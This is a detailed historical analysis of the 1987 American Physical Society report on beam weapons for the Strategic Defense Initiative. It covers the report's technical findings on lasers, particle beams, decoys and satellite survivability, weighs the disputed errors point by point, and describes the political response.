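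The table omits the excimer laser's overall efficiency, which was 2 to 7%. Producing an average of 1 GW of light would therefore take 14 to 50 GW of input power for as long as the battle lasted. Free-electron lasers had reached peaks of about 1 GW, but at a wavelength of 8 mm, which is thousands of times too long. Shortening the wavelength while keeping the power depended on several effects that existed only in theory. The group gave no required or demonstrated power for the X-ray laser in its conclusions, but noted that the atmosphere would limit the weapon to altitudes above about 80 km.

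Richard Zare, who co-wrote the study, compared the task to scaling up a car by a factor of a thousand. It isn't obvious whether that means the weight, the volume or the speed, and, he said, "you may have to rethink the whole thing." A laser is harder to scale up than a car, because a very intense beam changes the material it passes through. The improvements also had to be compatible, since doubling a laser's power doesn't make the beam more intense if it then spreads over twice the area.

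### Lasers on the ground

A laser on the ground can be as heavy as necessary, but its light must travel a long way. In the arrangement the group considered, a large telescope sends the beam up to a relay mirror in a very high orbit. The relay mirror reflects it to one of many "fighting mirrors" in lower orbits, and that mirror aims it at a missile. The long path largely explains why the ground-based lasers in the table need so much more power than the 20 MW chemical laser in space. It may also explain the iodine laser's high requirement, since that laser can operate from the ground.

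To explain the 1 GW figure, Bloembergen and Patel started with Canavan's alternative of about 50 smaller ground lasers of 4 MW each. A single laser doing the work of all of them would need 200 MW. They then multiplied by at least five because relay mirrors of limited size could not focus the beam over such a distance to as small a spot as Canavan assumed.

For the excimer laser, which hits its target with short, intense pulses, they estimated that each shot had to deliver about 25 megajoules to the missile, or 5 kilojoules per square centimetre over half a square metre. Three-quarters of the light would be lost on the way, so the laser had to emit 100 megajoules per shot. At ten shots a second, that is again 1 GW. The result depends most on the size of the spot, which was the co-chairs' main remaining disagreement with Canavan.

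Clouds block laser beams, so the defence would need spare sites. The group calculated that with five independent sites, at least one would have clear sky 99.7% of the time, and that with seven the figure would be 99.97%. If each site is cloudy with probability q, all five are cloudy at once with probability q⁵. Setting q⁵ equal to 0.003 gives q = 0.31, so each site would have to be clear about 69% of the time. The seven-site figure gives the same q, which suggests that the group used this model. Clouds would block every site for about 26 hours a year with five sites, and for less than three hours with seven.

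The calculation assumes that the weather at each site is unrelated to the weather at the others, so the group wanted the sites farther apart than the width of a typical weather pattern. It also assumes that the attack comes at a random time. A Soviet planner with a weather map could have waited for a cloudy day, although with seven sites that might have taken a long time. The precaution required five to seven enormous lasers for every one used in the battle, each with several telescopes a few kilometres apart to avoid local clouds.

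Even in clear air, the turbulence that makes stars twinkle would smear an outgoing laser beam. Engineers can correct this with a flexible mirror that small motors, called actuators, bend to cancel the distortion. They work out the correction from light that a beacon, placed just ahead of the relay mirror, sends down through the same air. Experiments on Mount Haleakala in Hawaii had done this with fewer than 100 actuators, but a weapon would need more than 10,000, all readjusting about a thousand times a second.

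Those experiments also used weak beams. A powerful beam heats the air along its path, and the hot air acts as a lens that spreads the light, an effect called thermal blooming. The group thought this distortion might become impossible to correct at high power. Adding actuators is mostly a matter of engineering and money, but nobody could know in advance whether correction would work at full power.

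### Finding the targets

To hold a 70 cm spot on a booster 2,000 km away, a weapon must point to within a fraction of a microradian. A microradian is the angle that 1 m covers at a distance of 1,000 km. Infrared sensors can easily detect a missile's exhaust plume, but the plume is much brighter than the missile. The missile's position inside the plume depends on altitude, fuel and motor, and the attacker can alter the plume in ways the defender cannot predict. The group concluded that the defence would also need radar, or an optical equivalent that bounces laser light off the target. If neither could work with a few satellites, the defence might need hundreds or thousands.

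Once the engines stop, the plume disappears. The bus and its warheads are at about room temperature and glow faintly at wavelengths of 8 to 12 micrometres. A telescope's blur is roughly the wavelength it observes divided by the width of its mirror, so locating the bus and warheads to within a microradian would take a mirror more than 10 m wide.

To destroy 90% of the boosters, a defence must detect more than 90% of them, because it will fail to destroy some that it detects. It must also have almost no false alarms, since a false alarm in peacetime could set off the whole system.

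The group emphasised the boost phase most because of decoys. It estimated that the existing Soviet boosters could release 500,000 or more warheads and decoys, well above the Fletcher panel's reported estimate of 20,000 to 200,000. If a boost-phase defence destroyed 80% of the missiles before they released anything, the rest would still send 100,000 objects into space. Each additional percentage point of missiles that got through would add 5,000 objects, so a defence that destroyed only 70% would leave 150,000.

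The later layers would have to handle whatever was left. The group expected their performance to collapse "catastrophically rather than linearly" once there were more objects than they could track. A system designed for 100,000 objects but faced with 150,000 might do much worse than miss the extra 50,000, presumably because it could lose track of objects it had already sorted.

Cheap decoys work because radar and infrared sensors mostly detect surfaces. An attacker can put a warhead inside a balloon and surround it with empty balloons that look the same. Mass is harder to fake, and beams might reveal it. A particle beam makes a heavy warhead emit more radiation than an empty balloon, and a laser pulse changes a light object's velocity more than a heavy one's.

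To examine an object, a neutral particle beam would need to stay on it for only a tenth to a thousandth of the time needed to destroy a booster, but it might have to switch targets more than ten times a second. At ten a second, one beam would take almost three hours to examine 100,000 objects. To finish within an intercontinental missile's midcourse phase, which lasts about 20 minutes, eight or nine beams would have to be in range throughout. The group described the approach as being at a conceptual and early experimental stage.

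### Power and survival in orbit

Each satellite would need electricity to stay cool, hold its position, communicate and run its radars. The group estimated that this would take 100 to 700 kilowatts of continuous power. It thought every satellite would therefore need a nuclear reactor, putting perhaps a hundred or more reactors in orbit. SDIO's estimates were lower, but the co-chairs answered that even a few tens of kilowatts would require reactors, since large solar panels make easy targets.

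Firing the weapons would take far more power. In the preprint, the group estimated that electrically driven weapons such as particle beams would need 1 GW, which would use more than five tonnes of fuel a minute on each platform. This was the other conclusion the group revised for the journal, to avoid confusion. According to Canavan and colleagues, the co-chairs' figure for a neutral particle beam was 200 MW, within a range of 100 MW to 1 GW that depended on distance and how quickly the beam changed targets.

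The satellites would also have to survive an attack, and the group called their survival "highly questionable at present", partly because a beam too weak to destroy missiles may still destroy satellites. Intensity falls with the square of the distance, so with the same mirror and wavelength, a 200 kW laser at 200 km would produce the same intensity as the 20 MW laser at 2,000 km. An attacker would also have much more time to target a satellite, which moves in a known orbit, than a booster like the one in Carter's example, which burns for under three minutes. A satellite's sensors and mirrors are also often more fragile than a shielded booster.

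The Soviet Union could therefore have had a useful weapon against the American defence well before that defence was ready. The same research would help both sides, and the attacker's weapon was easier to build. This was perhaps the most awkward conclusion for the programme, because the problem would remain even if work on the beams succeeded completely.

A satellite could cover its mirrors in quiet times, for example, but it would have to expose them when it went on alert, which is when an attacker would strike. The reflective coatings could withstand about 100 kilowatts per square centimetre at a wavelength of around 3 micrometres. The limit might be much lower at other wavelengths, and the attacker could choose the wavelength. The X-ray laser was a special danger because a nuclear explosive packs so much energy into so little weight that an attacker could keep the device on the ground and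 launch it at the last moment. The attacker could also use space mines, interceptors or ordinary nuclear warheads. The United States would have to put up its satellites one by one, so for years it would have a partial system that was less able to defend itself.

Ground-based lasers would be few, large and valuable, and an attacker could target them with cruise missiles or saboteurs. The missile defence could not stop these threats, so the country would need other ways to protect the lasers.

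The Soviet Union could also modify its missiles. Bloembergen and Patel estimated that covering a large Soviet missile evenly with 1 gram of shielding per square centimetre would add about 3 tonnes, leaving it able to carry 60 to 70% of its warheads. Canavan expected a heavier penalty, but he assumed twice as much shielding. Spinning the missile once a second would spread a continuous beam's heat around its body. Wood and Canavan thought this impractical for existing missiles, but even they agreed that the laser would then have to be two or three times as bright.

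A fast-burning booster that burned out at 80 to 90 km would escape neutral particle beams. Beams of the energy the group considered cannot work below about 120 km, because collisions with the air strip electrons from the beam's atoms and leave them charged. The bus would still have to climb higher before releasing its load, and both sides in the debate agreed that the bus would remain a valuable target.

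The group did not claim to know how much these responses would cost the attacker, writing only that they "may be less difficult and costly" than the defence's own task. But it had good reason to say that the Soviet Union would have many years to prepare them. A defence designed against the missiles of 1987 would probably face different missiles by the time it was ready.

### What the group left out, and its forecast

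The group listed the requirements for a beam defence and said it had examined most of them in some detail. It had not examined the terminal phase, where it did not expect beams to be important. It also had not examined whether equipment would work after years dormant in space, or whether the command and communications system could survive a war.

The group excluded projectile interceptors, so the gaps it found don't show whether a defence made of them would work. It also left out battle-management software, cost and arms control, so a beam system could close every gap in the table and still be unreliable, unaffordable or unwise. Pake thought the problems of scaling up and combining the parts could well matter most, and he expected them to be of "unprecedented complexity".

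In its first chapter the group also said that nobody could foresee beam weapons becoming a substantial part of a missile defence before 2000. It based this on earlier large systems, whose technology was usually frozen several years before deployment and whose basic science was settled more than a decade before that. By this rule 2000 was an optimistic date. If the science needed ten more years from 1987, the first deployment would come well after the turn of the century. The group gave only an earliest date and did not predict whether deployment would ever happen.

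The estimate of a decade of research is less firm than the gaps, because it rests on the judgement of experienced people rather than on physics and measurement. Avizonis, a co-author, said after the release that a single figure of ten years was a great overgeneralisation, because some components were much more mature than others. He said the work might take longer or a lot less time, and that the group had not tried to examine it item by item in any great detail. SDIO's directed-energy office made a similar complaint. But Wood and Canavan, who attacked much of the report in a statement that SDIO reprinted, remarked that a development time of a decade came as no surprise to people in the field.

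Based on its estimate, the group warned against moving a weapon from research to engineering tests too soon. Doing so would tend to freeze the technology at a level too low for its purpose and use up money that could have gone to more promising ideas.

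## Were the critics right that the report contained large errors?

On 19 May 1987, less than four weeks after the report came out, Lowell Wood of Livermore and Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos told Republican members of Congress that it contained errors of factors of 10 to 100 on vital matters, and in one case a factor of 160. They said that all of these errors made a defence against Soviet missiles look harder than it was. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the society, appeared with them and criticized the report more harshly. Their statement, which SDIO reprinted, drew on a 70-page technical paper by Canavan, which Los Alamos issued in a formal version a year later as *Directed Energy Concepts for Strategic Defense* (1988). Two days after the briefing, the Heritage Foundation's *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* (1987) repeated the charges and called on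 the society to withdraw the report and start again.

The study group replied in writing on 18 June. In November Canavan and colleagues argued ten of the disputed points in print. Canavan stated each charge, and the co-chairs, Bloembergen and Patel, answered it. By then the critics had scaled back several of their charges.

### The chemical laser

Wood and Canavan were right about the chemical laser. In the first of the report's 26 conclusions, the group wrote that lasers burning hydrogen or deuterium with fluorine had exceeded 200 kW and needed at least 100 times more power. In chapter 3, it wrote that the same lasers had exceeded 1 MW. The requirement was 20 MW, so the gap was a factor of 20 rather than 100.

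According to Physics Today (1987), the group had used the right number in an early draft, but SDIO altered it during the security review. When SDIO relented and allowed the correct figure back in, the group changed chapter 3 but forgot the summary, which one author called "an editorial boo-boo."

According to Canavan in the November debate, SDIO replied that it had commented only on classification and that content and editing were the society's responsibility. That doesn't really contradict the authors' account, because an official who rules that 1 MW is secret is commenting on classification, and the correct number still has to come out of the text. SDIO caused the error, and the authors failed to remove it when they could.

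Strictly speaking, the sentence about 200 kW was true, since a laser that produces 1 MW has exceeded 200 kW. The group cited a 1983 issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum for it, which fits its practice of replacing disputed material with public references. But the factor of 100 was wrong, and it affected more than one conclusion. The society's press release listed as its first major finding, in capital letters, that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. Chemical lasers, the most mature candidates, did not need a hundredfold increase in power. Wood and Canavan pointed out that most reporters would have read only the summary.

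The co-chairs denied that the error was deliberate, and their denial is easy to believe because chapter 3 describes the megawatt laser they would have been trying to hide.

The critics put the gap at less than a factor of ten. That estimate is defensible if the best laser produced a little over 2 MW, the output later published for the Navy's MIRACL. But Wood and Canavan conceded that no single device had yet combined the necessary power, efficiency and beam quality. The record-holding design also could not scale much further.

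### The factor of 160

The largest discrepancy alleged in the May statement concerned the excimer laser. Wood and Canavan said the report's formulas gave a power requirement of 6 MW, whereas its summary called for 1 GW.

Canavan and colleagues set out the sums. Canavan accepted the group's figure of 5 kilojoules per square centimetre, but took a spot with a radius of 10 cm, which has an area of 314 square centimetres:

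5 kJ/cm² × 314 cm² = 1.57 MJ on the target

With the group's allowance for losses on the way to the target, the laser must emit four times as much, about 6 MJ. The group's own figure was 100 MJ.

Canavan took the 10 cm figure from one of the report's equations. The co-chairs replied that he had misunderstood the equation's purpose. It gives the smallest spot for which a simple one-dimensional model of damage is valid, so experimenters can use it to decide how wide a spot they need in the laboratory. It does not predict how tightly a ground-based laser can focus on a missile after its light has passed through the atmosphere and bounced off at least two mirrors in space. The co-chairs expected a spot of between 30 cm and 1 m, with at least 10 to 20 times the area that Canavan had assumed. A radius of 40 cm gives 16 times the area, which requires 25 MJ on the target and 100 MJ at the laser.

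The co-chairs had the stronger argument. A spot 20 cm across, seen from 2,000 km away, covers a tenth of a microradian. Diffraction would spread light of 0.25 micrometres from even a perfect 4 m mirror to about 12 cm at that distance. A 20 cm spot is therefore possible in principle, but it leaves very little room for vibration, aiming errors and remaining distortion from the air. In the debate, Canavan did not explain how a ground-based system would achieve this precision.

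Their own figure of 100 MJ was also imprecise. If 30 cm and 1 m are radii, like Canavan's 10 cm, the laser would have to emit between 57 and 630 MJ, so 100 MJ is a reasonable but rough choice towards the low end of that range.

Even with Canavan's spot, the factor of 160 was wrong. His 6 MW is the power of one laser that fires 6 MJ once a second. To destroy 1,000 missiles in 100 seconds he needed ten of them, and in November he gave the total as 60 MW. The group's 1 GW was for a single laser doing the whole job, at 100 MJ a shot and ten shots a second. Comparing like with like:

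1,000 MW ÷ 60 MW ≈ 17

A factor of ten in the original charge therefore came from comparing one laser with a whole system. The remaining factor of 17 came from the dispute over the size of the spot. Wood and Canavan also tested the wrong sentence in the preprint. It gave 1 GW as the power needed to kill by steady heating, but they checked it against a formula for damage by pulses. The two calculations happen to give the same number.

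The study group did not defend itself well at first. In June Patel told Physics Today that the formula was about X-rays and that Canavan had wrongly applied it to excimer lasers. He admitted that the group should have put X-rays in the section's heading. The section does follow one on X-ray impulses, so someone reading the report in order might have understood. Canavan, who had briefed the group himself in August 1985, replied that it had received this same calculation as one for excimer lasers. By November the co-chairs had stopped mentioning X-rays and were arguing from the size of the spot, using the same 5 kilojoules per square centimetre as Canavan.

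The changed explanation suggests that the group had not shown clearly enough where the 100 MJ figure came from, but it does not make the figure wrong. Canavan followed the equations in the text and got an answer 16 times smaller, so he was entitled to complain.

The co-chairs had also argued that SDIO had in effect agreed with them by demoting the excimer laser to a backup. Canavan replied, "Physics determines what is right; budgets, only what is popular." He also pointed out that all beam weapons were backups to kinetic-energy weapons.

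The dispute mattered less to the report's main finding than one might expect from the size of the alleged errors. The best excimer laser had produced about 10 kilojoules in a pulse. If Canavan was right about everything, a weapon needed 600 times that energy instead of 10,000 times.

### One large laser or many small ones

Wood and Canavan claimed another hundredfold error, this time in the free-electron laser, but they compared figures that measure different things. Their figure of 10 MW was the electricity needed by a small 4 MW laser in orbit, while the report's 1 GW was the light emitted by a large laser on the ground. In November Canavan put the error at a factor of 50 and blamed it partly on the assumption that one laser must attack every missile.

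Canavan's alternative was 50 to 100 smaller lasers on the ground. The co-chairs objected that he had left out the relay mirrors, at least one of which would be needed for every laser in action. Because of clouds, the defence would also have to build 50 to 70 lasers to have ten able to fire. They said that SDIO's system designers had dropped the idea. Canavan reported that SDIO had told a House committee in September that there was no basis for assuming a single laser. Both accounts may be true, since SDIO could reject many small lasers without wanting a single large one.

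The co-chairs' defence of the 1 GW figure has a weak step, which Canavan did not raise in the debate. They multiplied 4 MW by 50 lasers to get 200 MW, then by at least five for the larger spot. But they had just remarked that 50 lasers might be too many, because most of the fighting mirrors would be on the wrong side of the world during an attack. If only ten mirrors were in range, as Canavan assumed elsewhere, ten lasers could serve them, and the same calculation would give 40 MW, then 200 MW. So even by the co-chairs' reasoning, 1 GW may be about five times too high, though the laser's peak power would still have had to rise more than ten-thousandfold.

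Canavan made a more careful case for small lasers in orbit. He argued that the number of satellites a defence needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their brightness. If a satellite's mass is proportional to its brightness, the mass of the whole fleet rises with the square root of brightness, so small lasers are cheaper overall. In May, he and Wood had mentioned a 5 MW laser with a 4 m mirror, which they called less than a factor of three beyond existing lasers. It would be a twenty-fifth as bright as the 20 MW laser with a 10 m mirror. By Canavan's rule, the fleet would need five times as many satellites but weigh a fifth as much.

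A dimmer laser must get closer to its target. This one would produce the same intensity at 400 km as the larger laser at 2,000 km. Canavan thought 2,000 km was far too long anyway, and used a formula for the radius of the zone that each satellite must cover:

R = 2 × (radius of the Earth) ÷ √(z × N)

Here N is the number of satellites, and z, about 3, accounts for orbits that concentrate them over the launch sites. With 100 satellites, R is about 740 km. The average horizontal distance to a missile is shorter, about 520 km, so the average range from an altitude of 500 km is 720 km. A beam is nearly eight times as intense at that range as at 2,000 km.

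Lower orbits do reduce the power needed, and Bloembergen and Patel did not dispute this, but they regarded 500 km as the lowest plausible altitude. They also objected that Canavan had sized his lasers for existing Soviet missiles and had assumed fast switching between targets, excellent beams and low losses, though no one had come close to demonstrating any of these at full scale. Above all, they thought that large numbers of weak satellites in low orbits would be the hardest kind to protect.

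Canavan's fleet was better only if it could survive, and nobody knew in 1987 whether it could. The idea had support inside the programme. The head of SDIO's directed-energy office co-wrote *Constellation Sizing for Modest Directed Energy Platforms* (Canavan and Hammond, 1988).

### Power in orbit

The critics found a real fault in the report's treatment of particle beams but exaggerated it. The group wrote in the preprint that electrically driven weapons, "e.g., particle beam accelerators", would need 1 GW. Wood and Canavan, in a statement that SDIO included in its collection, multiplied a current of 0.1 amperes by 100 million volts to get a beam of 10 MW. At three watts of electricity per watt of beam, the weapon would need 30 MW, so they accused the group of a roughly 30-fold error.

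But the group had specified a few hundred million volts, not 100 million. When Canavan redid the calculation in November with 250 million volts, he got a beam of 25 MW and an input of about 80 MW. The co-chairs' later estimate of the input was 200 MW. The preprint's figure was therefore five times too high by the co-chairs' estimate and about twelve times too high by Canavan's. Those two estimates still differed by a factor of 2.5, partly because Canavan and the co-chairs disagreed about how much of the beam the machine would lose when it stripped the extra electrons from its ions.

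They also disagreed about how much damage was enough. Canavan said that the group's criterion of 100 joules per gram would melt components or set off high explosive, while 10 would destroy the electronics and, according to SDIO, about 1 would upset them. The group noted in its summary that a weaker beam could disrupt electronics, but that the effect would vary between missiles and the defender might not be able to tell whether it had worked. A commander who can't tell whether a missile has been disabled has to shoot again, so the group's caution was sensible.

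The critics also disputed the group's estimate that satellites would need 100 to 700 kilowatts in quiet times. Wood and Canavan said that most would need a few kilowatts, and that even the largest in SDIO's main designs used little more than 10. In its June reply, the group narrowed its estimate to around 100 kilowatts and said that SDIO officials had given it estimates about half as large. The preprint's upper limit was 14 times SDIO's figure of some 50 kilowatts, and the critics' figure for the largest satellites was about a fifth of it. Part of the difference came from radar. The group thought the defence would need radar for tracking, but Wood and Canavan said SDIO had no plans to put it in orbit.

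Canavan declared the matter closed because solar panels could supply 50 kilowatts. The co-chairs still wanted nuclear reactors. They said solar cells would be easy to hit and would suffer radiation damage over ten years in orbit. These are reasons to prefer a reactor, but they do not establish the group's earlier claim that every satellite must have one.

### Soviet missiles and a telescope mirror

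The critics also said that the group had underestimated how hard it would be for the Soviet Union to shield its missiles. In one example in the report, a large Soviet missile carried 6 tonnes of shielding and kept five of its ten warheads. The group had divided the shielding among the missile's stages in proportion to their mass. Wood and Canavan pointed out that an even coating has to be divided by surface area instead. This puts more weight on the upper stages and the bus, where it reduces the payload most because the missile carries them much further than the first stage. With 6 tonnes of shielding, they said, the missile would lose five to ten warheads, and if it also carried decoys it might have only one or two left.

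The co-chairs accepted the calculation for an even coat, but replied that 6 tonnes was twice the shielding they had assumed when they set the required laser powers. They estimated that with half as much, the missile would keep six or seven warheads. So the critics were right about the method, but with the right amount of shielding, the missile would lose fewer warheads than in the report's original example.

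Two other charges proved weak. Wood and Canavan had ridiculed the idea of spinning a missile to spread the heat, saying it was the sort of thing a bright undergraduate might suggest. By November, Canavan was arguing only that a missile would have to turn at least once a second for spinning to have any effect. The co-chairs were by then saying that whether the Soviet Union could adapt existing missiles depended on details of their design, and nobody showed that it was impossible.

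The charge about fast-burning boosters was later dropped. In May, Wood and Canavan called it a "rather ruinous contradiction" that the group had dismissed particle beams against such boosters even though its graph showed that the bus must climb to about 150 km before releasing decoys. A beam could attack the bus for roughly 12 seconds during that climb. In November, Canavan wrote that there was no significant disagreement, and the co-chairs said the original text was correct.

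Wood and Canavan also said that the group's main public reference on the X-ray laser, an article in Nature, was ludicrously wrong about the weapon's military value. They gave no calculation or explanation. They may have had good reasons that were secret, but outsiders could not check the charge, just as they could not check the group's own remarks on the X-ray laser.

Russell Seitz made the most extreme accusation, in a letter to the Wall Street Journal on 15 July. The group had written that the "total system cost" of the Hubble Space Telescope's 2.4 m mirror was about $1.2 billion. Seitz took this as the price of the mirror itself, which had cost $5 million to make. Canavan cited the letter in his closing statement, which described calculations "off by factors of 2ⁿ", with n as high as 20, or a factor of about a million.

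The phrase was badly worded and easy to misread, but the co-chairs said they had explained it to Seitz before his letter appeared. The mirror's price and the telescope's differ by a factor of 240, far less than a million. The group had made no cost estimates, so none of its conclusions depended on the figure. Canavan damaged his own case by repeating the claim, because none of his ten technical points involved a factor close to a million.

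### Did all the errors run one way?

Wood and Canavan's charge about the direction of the errors was more serious than their objection to any single number, because it suggested bias. Their fairly generous explanation was that physicists recheck results that surprise them, and that the group may have checked less carefully because its errors fit its expectation that missile defence was very hard.

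The three figures that the study group corrected or softened, for the chemical laser, the particle beam and the satellites' everyday power, had all been too pessimistic, which is some evidence of bias. But if errors fell in either direction at random, all three would be pessimistic one time in eight. The critics were also looking for mistakes that hurt the programme, and had little reason to report any that helped it.

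Some of the group's findings had favoured the defence. Canavan himself credited the report with correcting the earlier argument against SDI that missiles could release their warheads and decoys too low for the defence to reach. Soviet and American critics had claimed that particle beams could not work below 200 to 300 km, but the group lowered the limit to about 120 km. A panel determined to make beams look bad would probably have kept the higher figure.

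The critics' own mistakes were also one-sided, all making the defence look easier. They compared one excimer laser with a whole system, assumed a lower voltage for the particle beam than the group had specified, and assumed less power for the satellites than SDIO itself had estimated. Their theory about unchecked intuitions explains these mistakes at least as well as it explains the group's.

The critics had a stronger case about procedure. The society had not asked SDIO's directed-energy office for technical comments, although the office had the text for months, and it had not sent the report to anonymous referees. Wood and Canavan went too far in saying that none of the society's six reviewers had ever worked on military uses of directed energy, since Charles Townes had advised on laser weapons in the early 1960s. But an outside specialist who compared the summary with chapter 3 would probably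 have caught the chemical-laser error before the press did. Canavan told Physics Today that he thought of himself as a reviewer, and it would have been better for everyone if the society had made him one in 1986.

The physicist Edward Teller later complained that the society had refused to publish the critics' arguments alongside the report. Bloembergen replied in *Letters* that the critics had always been free to submit manuscripts. This doesn't fully answer Teller, because being free to submit a paper didn't guarantee them a place in the same issue as the report. Still, Physics Today published the critics' arguments within seven months of the report's release.

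### The same equations with different numbers

In their closing statement, the co-chairs wrote that the two sides did not disagree about the basic physics or the equations, and that the large differences came from the values each side used in the equations. Canavan accepted that the report might contain good physics, but thought its projections were so flawed that the society should redo or remove them.

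The co-chairs' description is accurate on most points. The energy of an excimer pulse depends on the square of the spot's radius, so a radius four times larger requires 16 times the energy. A laser's intensity depends on the square of the range, so the choice between 720 and 2,000 km changes the answer by a factor of nearly eight. Two competent physicists who make two such choices differently can easily end up a factor of 100 apart. But the 200 kW figure and the preprint's 1 GW for particle beams were mistakes, or at least very misleadingly worded, and no choice of parameters explains them.

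Many of the values differed because the group and Canavan were asking different questions. The group asked what it would take to protect the whole country from the missiles the Soviet Union might build in response to a defense. Canavan often asked what would be useful early on, against the missiles the Soviets already had. SDIO could have narrowed the dispute by settling on a design and a goal.

A partial check on the report's main finding came a year later, when Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged in *SDI* (1988) that it would take several more years of research to determine whether beam weapons were feasible. With more money than Congress had been providing, the answer might come in the mid-to-late 1990s, which is close to the study group's estimate of a decade. The check was not fully independent, because two members of the study group, Robert Clem and Jeremiah Sullivan,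 sat on the office's advisory panel, as did Michael May from the society's review committee. But the panel also included O'Dean Judd of Los Alamos, who had earlier joined Canavan in criticising Carter's 1984 paper on beam weapons.

### What the authors changed

The corrected report appeared in Reviews of Modern Physics in July 1987, after the study group had considered the criticisms made in May. According to Canavan, it now said that chemical-laser power had to rise by at least one order of magnitude instead of two. The factor of 20 is the more exact figure the co-chairs gave in the November debate. The group also reworded the conclusion about power for electrically driven weapons and the paragraph after it, and stated the cost of the Hubble mirror separately from that of the whole telescope. The change on particle beams was more than minor rewording, which is how the co-chairs described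 everything except the chemical-laser correction. Their own estimate was a fifth of the figure a reader would have taken from the preprint. They did not change the figures of 100 MJ for the excimer pulse and 1 GW for the free-electron laser, and said that none of Canavan's ten points required any further changes.

| Disputed point | Critics | Authors | Who was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical-laser gap | Less than 10 | 20 (preprint: 100) | The critics about the error; 20 is the better figure for the group's mission |
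| Excimer laser | 6 MJ a pulse, 60 MW in total | 100 MJ a pulse, 1 GW | Probably the authors, though they explained it badly; the factor of 160 was wrong |
| Free-electron laser on the ground | Many lasers of 4 MW | 1 GW from one laser | Unsettled; the critics ignored relay mirrors, and 1 GW may be five times too high |
| Range of lasers in orbit | About 720 km | About 2,000 km | Unsettled; it depends on whether low satellites could survive |
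| Particle-beam power | 30 MW, later 80 MW | 200 MW (preprint: 1 GW) | The critics that 1 GW was too high, but not by a factor of 30 |
| Satellites' everyday power | A few kilowatts to tens of kilowatts | About 100 kW (preprint: 100 to 700 kW) | The critics about the upper figures; the need for reactors was unsettled |
| Warheads left on a shielded missile | 3 to 5 out of 10 | 6 or 7 out of 10 | The critics about the method, the authors about the amount of shielding |
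| Spinning missiles | Impractical for existing missiles | Possible, depending on design | Unsettled |
| Fast-burning boosters | A contradiction in the report | No error | The authors; Canavan dropped the charge |
| Cost of the Hubble mirror | An error of up to a million | No cost estimates at all | The authors, though their wording was unclear |

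## How did the government and Congress respond, and did the study change policy?

SDIO responded within two days of the report's release, in a statement it reprinted in May. It said it was pleased that the society had taken up the President's challenge to scientists, and it accepted the technical chapters as an objective and independent appraisal. But it rejected the conclusions as "subjective and unduly pessimistic" about whether the technologies could be ready for a decision on full-scale development in the 1990s.

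On 22 May the directed-energy office repeated both judgements in a one-page summary. It called the chapters a valuable unclassified list of the main problems and thought they might attract talented people to the field. It said it would use the report as a benchmark for progress, and it offered officials a classified briefing on its own timetables.

SDIO had complained in April that the report was already out of date. It said that while the group was writing, SDIO's researchers had run a free-electron laser in visible light, cut the laser's wavelength by a factor of 800 and made the electron source that feeds it a hundred times brighter. These advances did not close the gap the group had described. If the researchers started from the 8 mm laser in the report, a factor of 800 brought them to 10 micrometres, still ten times too long. SDIO gave no power for either laser, and the group had found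 that power fell short by a factor of at least 100,000.

The particle-beam examples were stronger. The group had written that nobody had reported running a suitable ion source continuously, and SDIO now had one that ran continuously and produced 50% more current than a weapon needed. At Los Alamos, a test accelerator had carried the full current to 5 MeV without spoiling the beam. SDIO called the remaining step "a modest extrapolation", but a weapon needed a few hundred MeV, about 50 times as much, which was not far from the hundredfold gap the group had reported.

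Petras Avizonis, a co-author who had worked mainly on the report's chapter about controlling beams, was more hopeful than its summary. He had found no basic science that ruled the weapons out. The Albuquerque Tribune reported him as saying that the study showed SDI was feasible, but it did not quote him saying anything that strong. Avizonis compared technology to a gate that the country had to pass through before it could ask what a defence would cost, whether the Soviet Union could overcome it more cheaply and whether it would survive. The lack of a basic scientific obstacle is compatible with the group's finding that nobody yet knew whether engineers could make the required improvements, because a weapon can be physically possible and still too hard to build.

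Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was harsher, writing in the New York Times on 21 August that the society's scientists had "grabbed headlines" with a pessimistic study that contained important technical errors and covered only the most advanced technologies. He wanted to start deploying a first phase of the defence in 1994 or 1995, and wrote that the only real roadblocks were the cuts Congress had made. He was right that the study had little bearing on a first phase made of interceptor rockets, which the society had never offered to study. His article is in the Reagan Library's *Strategic Defense Initiative I (6 of 8)*, a folder of press cuttings and Pentagon papers from Max Green's files.

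### The campaign against the report

The Heritage Foundation had raised the same objection the day after the release. Holmes (1987), in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, called the study "basically good physics" but said it did nothing to weaken the case for deploying kinetic-energy weapons in the 1990s. Holmes also complained that the group had called the survival of a space-based defence "highly questionable" without seriously analysing the Soviet threat. That complaint was unfair, because the report had a chapter of nearly 30 pages on Soviet missiles and how they might change, and another of more than a dozen pages on survival.

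Holmes was much harsher four weeks later, in the 21 May article in which the Heritage Foundation called on the society to withdraw the report. He wrote that the critics' evidence amounted to a "damning indictment" of the report's scientific quality.

By then the campaign had reached Congress. On 6 May Representative Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican, sent his colleagues a letter headed "Falsehood flies on falcon's wings / While truth shuffles along in wooden shoes". He called the report "egregiously flawed" and attached a National Review column as evidence. According to the column, which drew on Canavan's paper, the group had overestimated the power needed to maintain satellites in orbit by a factor of 30. Physics Today put the difference between the two estimates at about a factor of two. Wood and Canavan had used the factor of 30 for the power needed to fire a particle beam, so someone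 may have confused the two figures.

The critics' main event was the briefing for the House Republican Research Committee on 19 May, though only a few Republican members came. The first speaker was Frederick Seitz, a former president of both the American Physical Society and the National Academy of Sciences. He now chaired SDI's scientific advisory committee, so he had both inside knowledge of the programme and a stake in it. He told the members that the report was "not worthy of serious consideration" in the national debate.

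Seitz's most serious charge was that the society was lowering its journals' standards because many physicists disliked SDI. He saw a sign of this in its plan to print the report in Reviews of Modern Physics without any accompanying criticism. He reminded his audience that German physics journals had begun to publish questionable work after the Nazis came to power, and that some Soviet scientists, especially in genetics, had distorted their work to suit the politics of the day.

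The comparison doesn't work because German and Soviet scientists had gone along with their governments, whereas the society was criticising a favourite project of its own government, which paid for much of its members' research. Pressure from fellow physicists was a more plausible danger, and the Hart poll gave Seitz some reason to worry about it. But the study group corrected the text before the journal printed it in July. The programme's own directed-energy office also evidently disagreed with Seitz, because three days after he told Congress to disregard the report, the office promised to use it as a benchmark.

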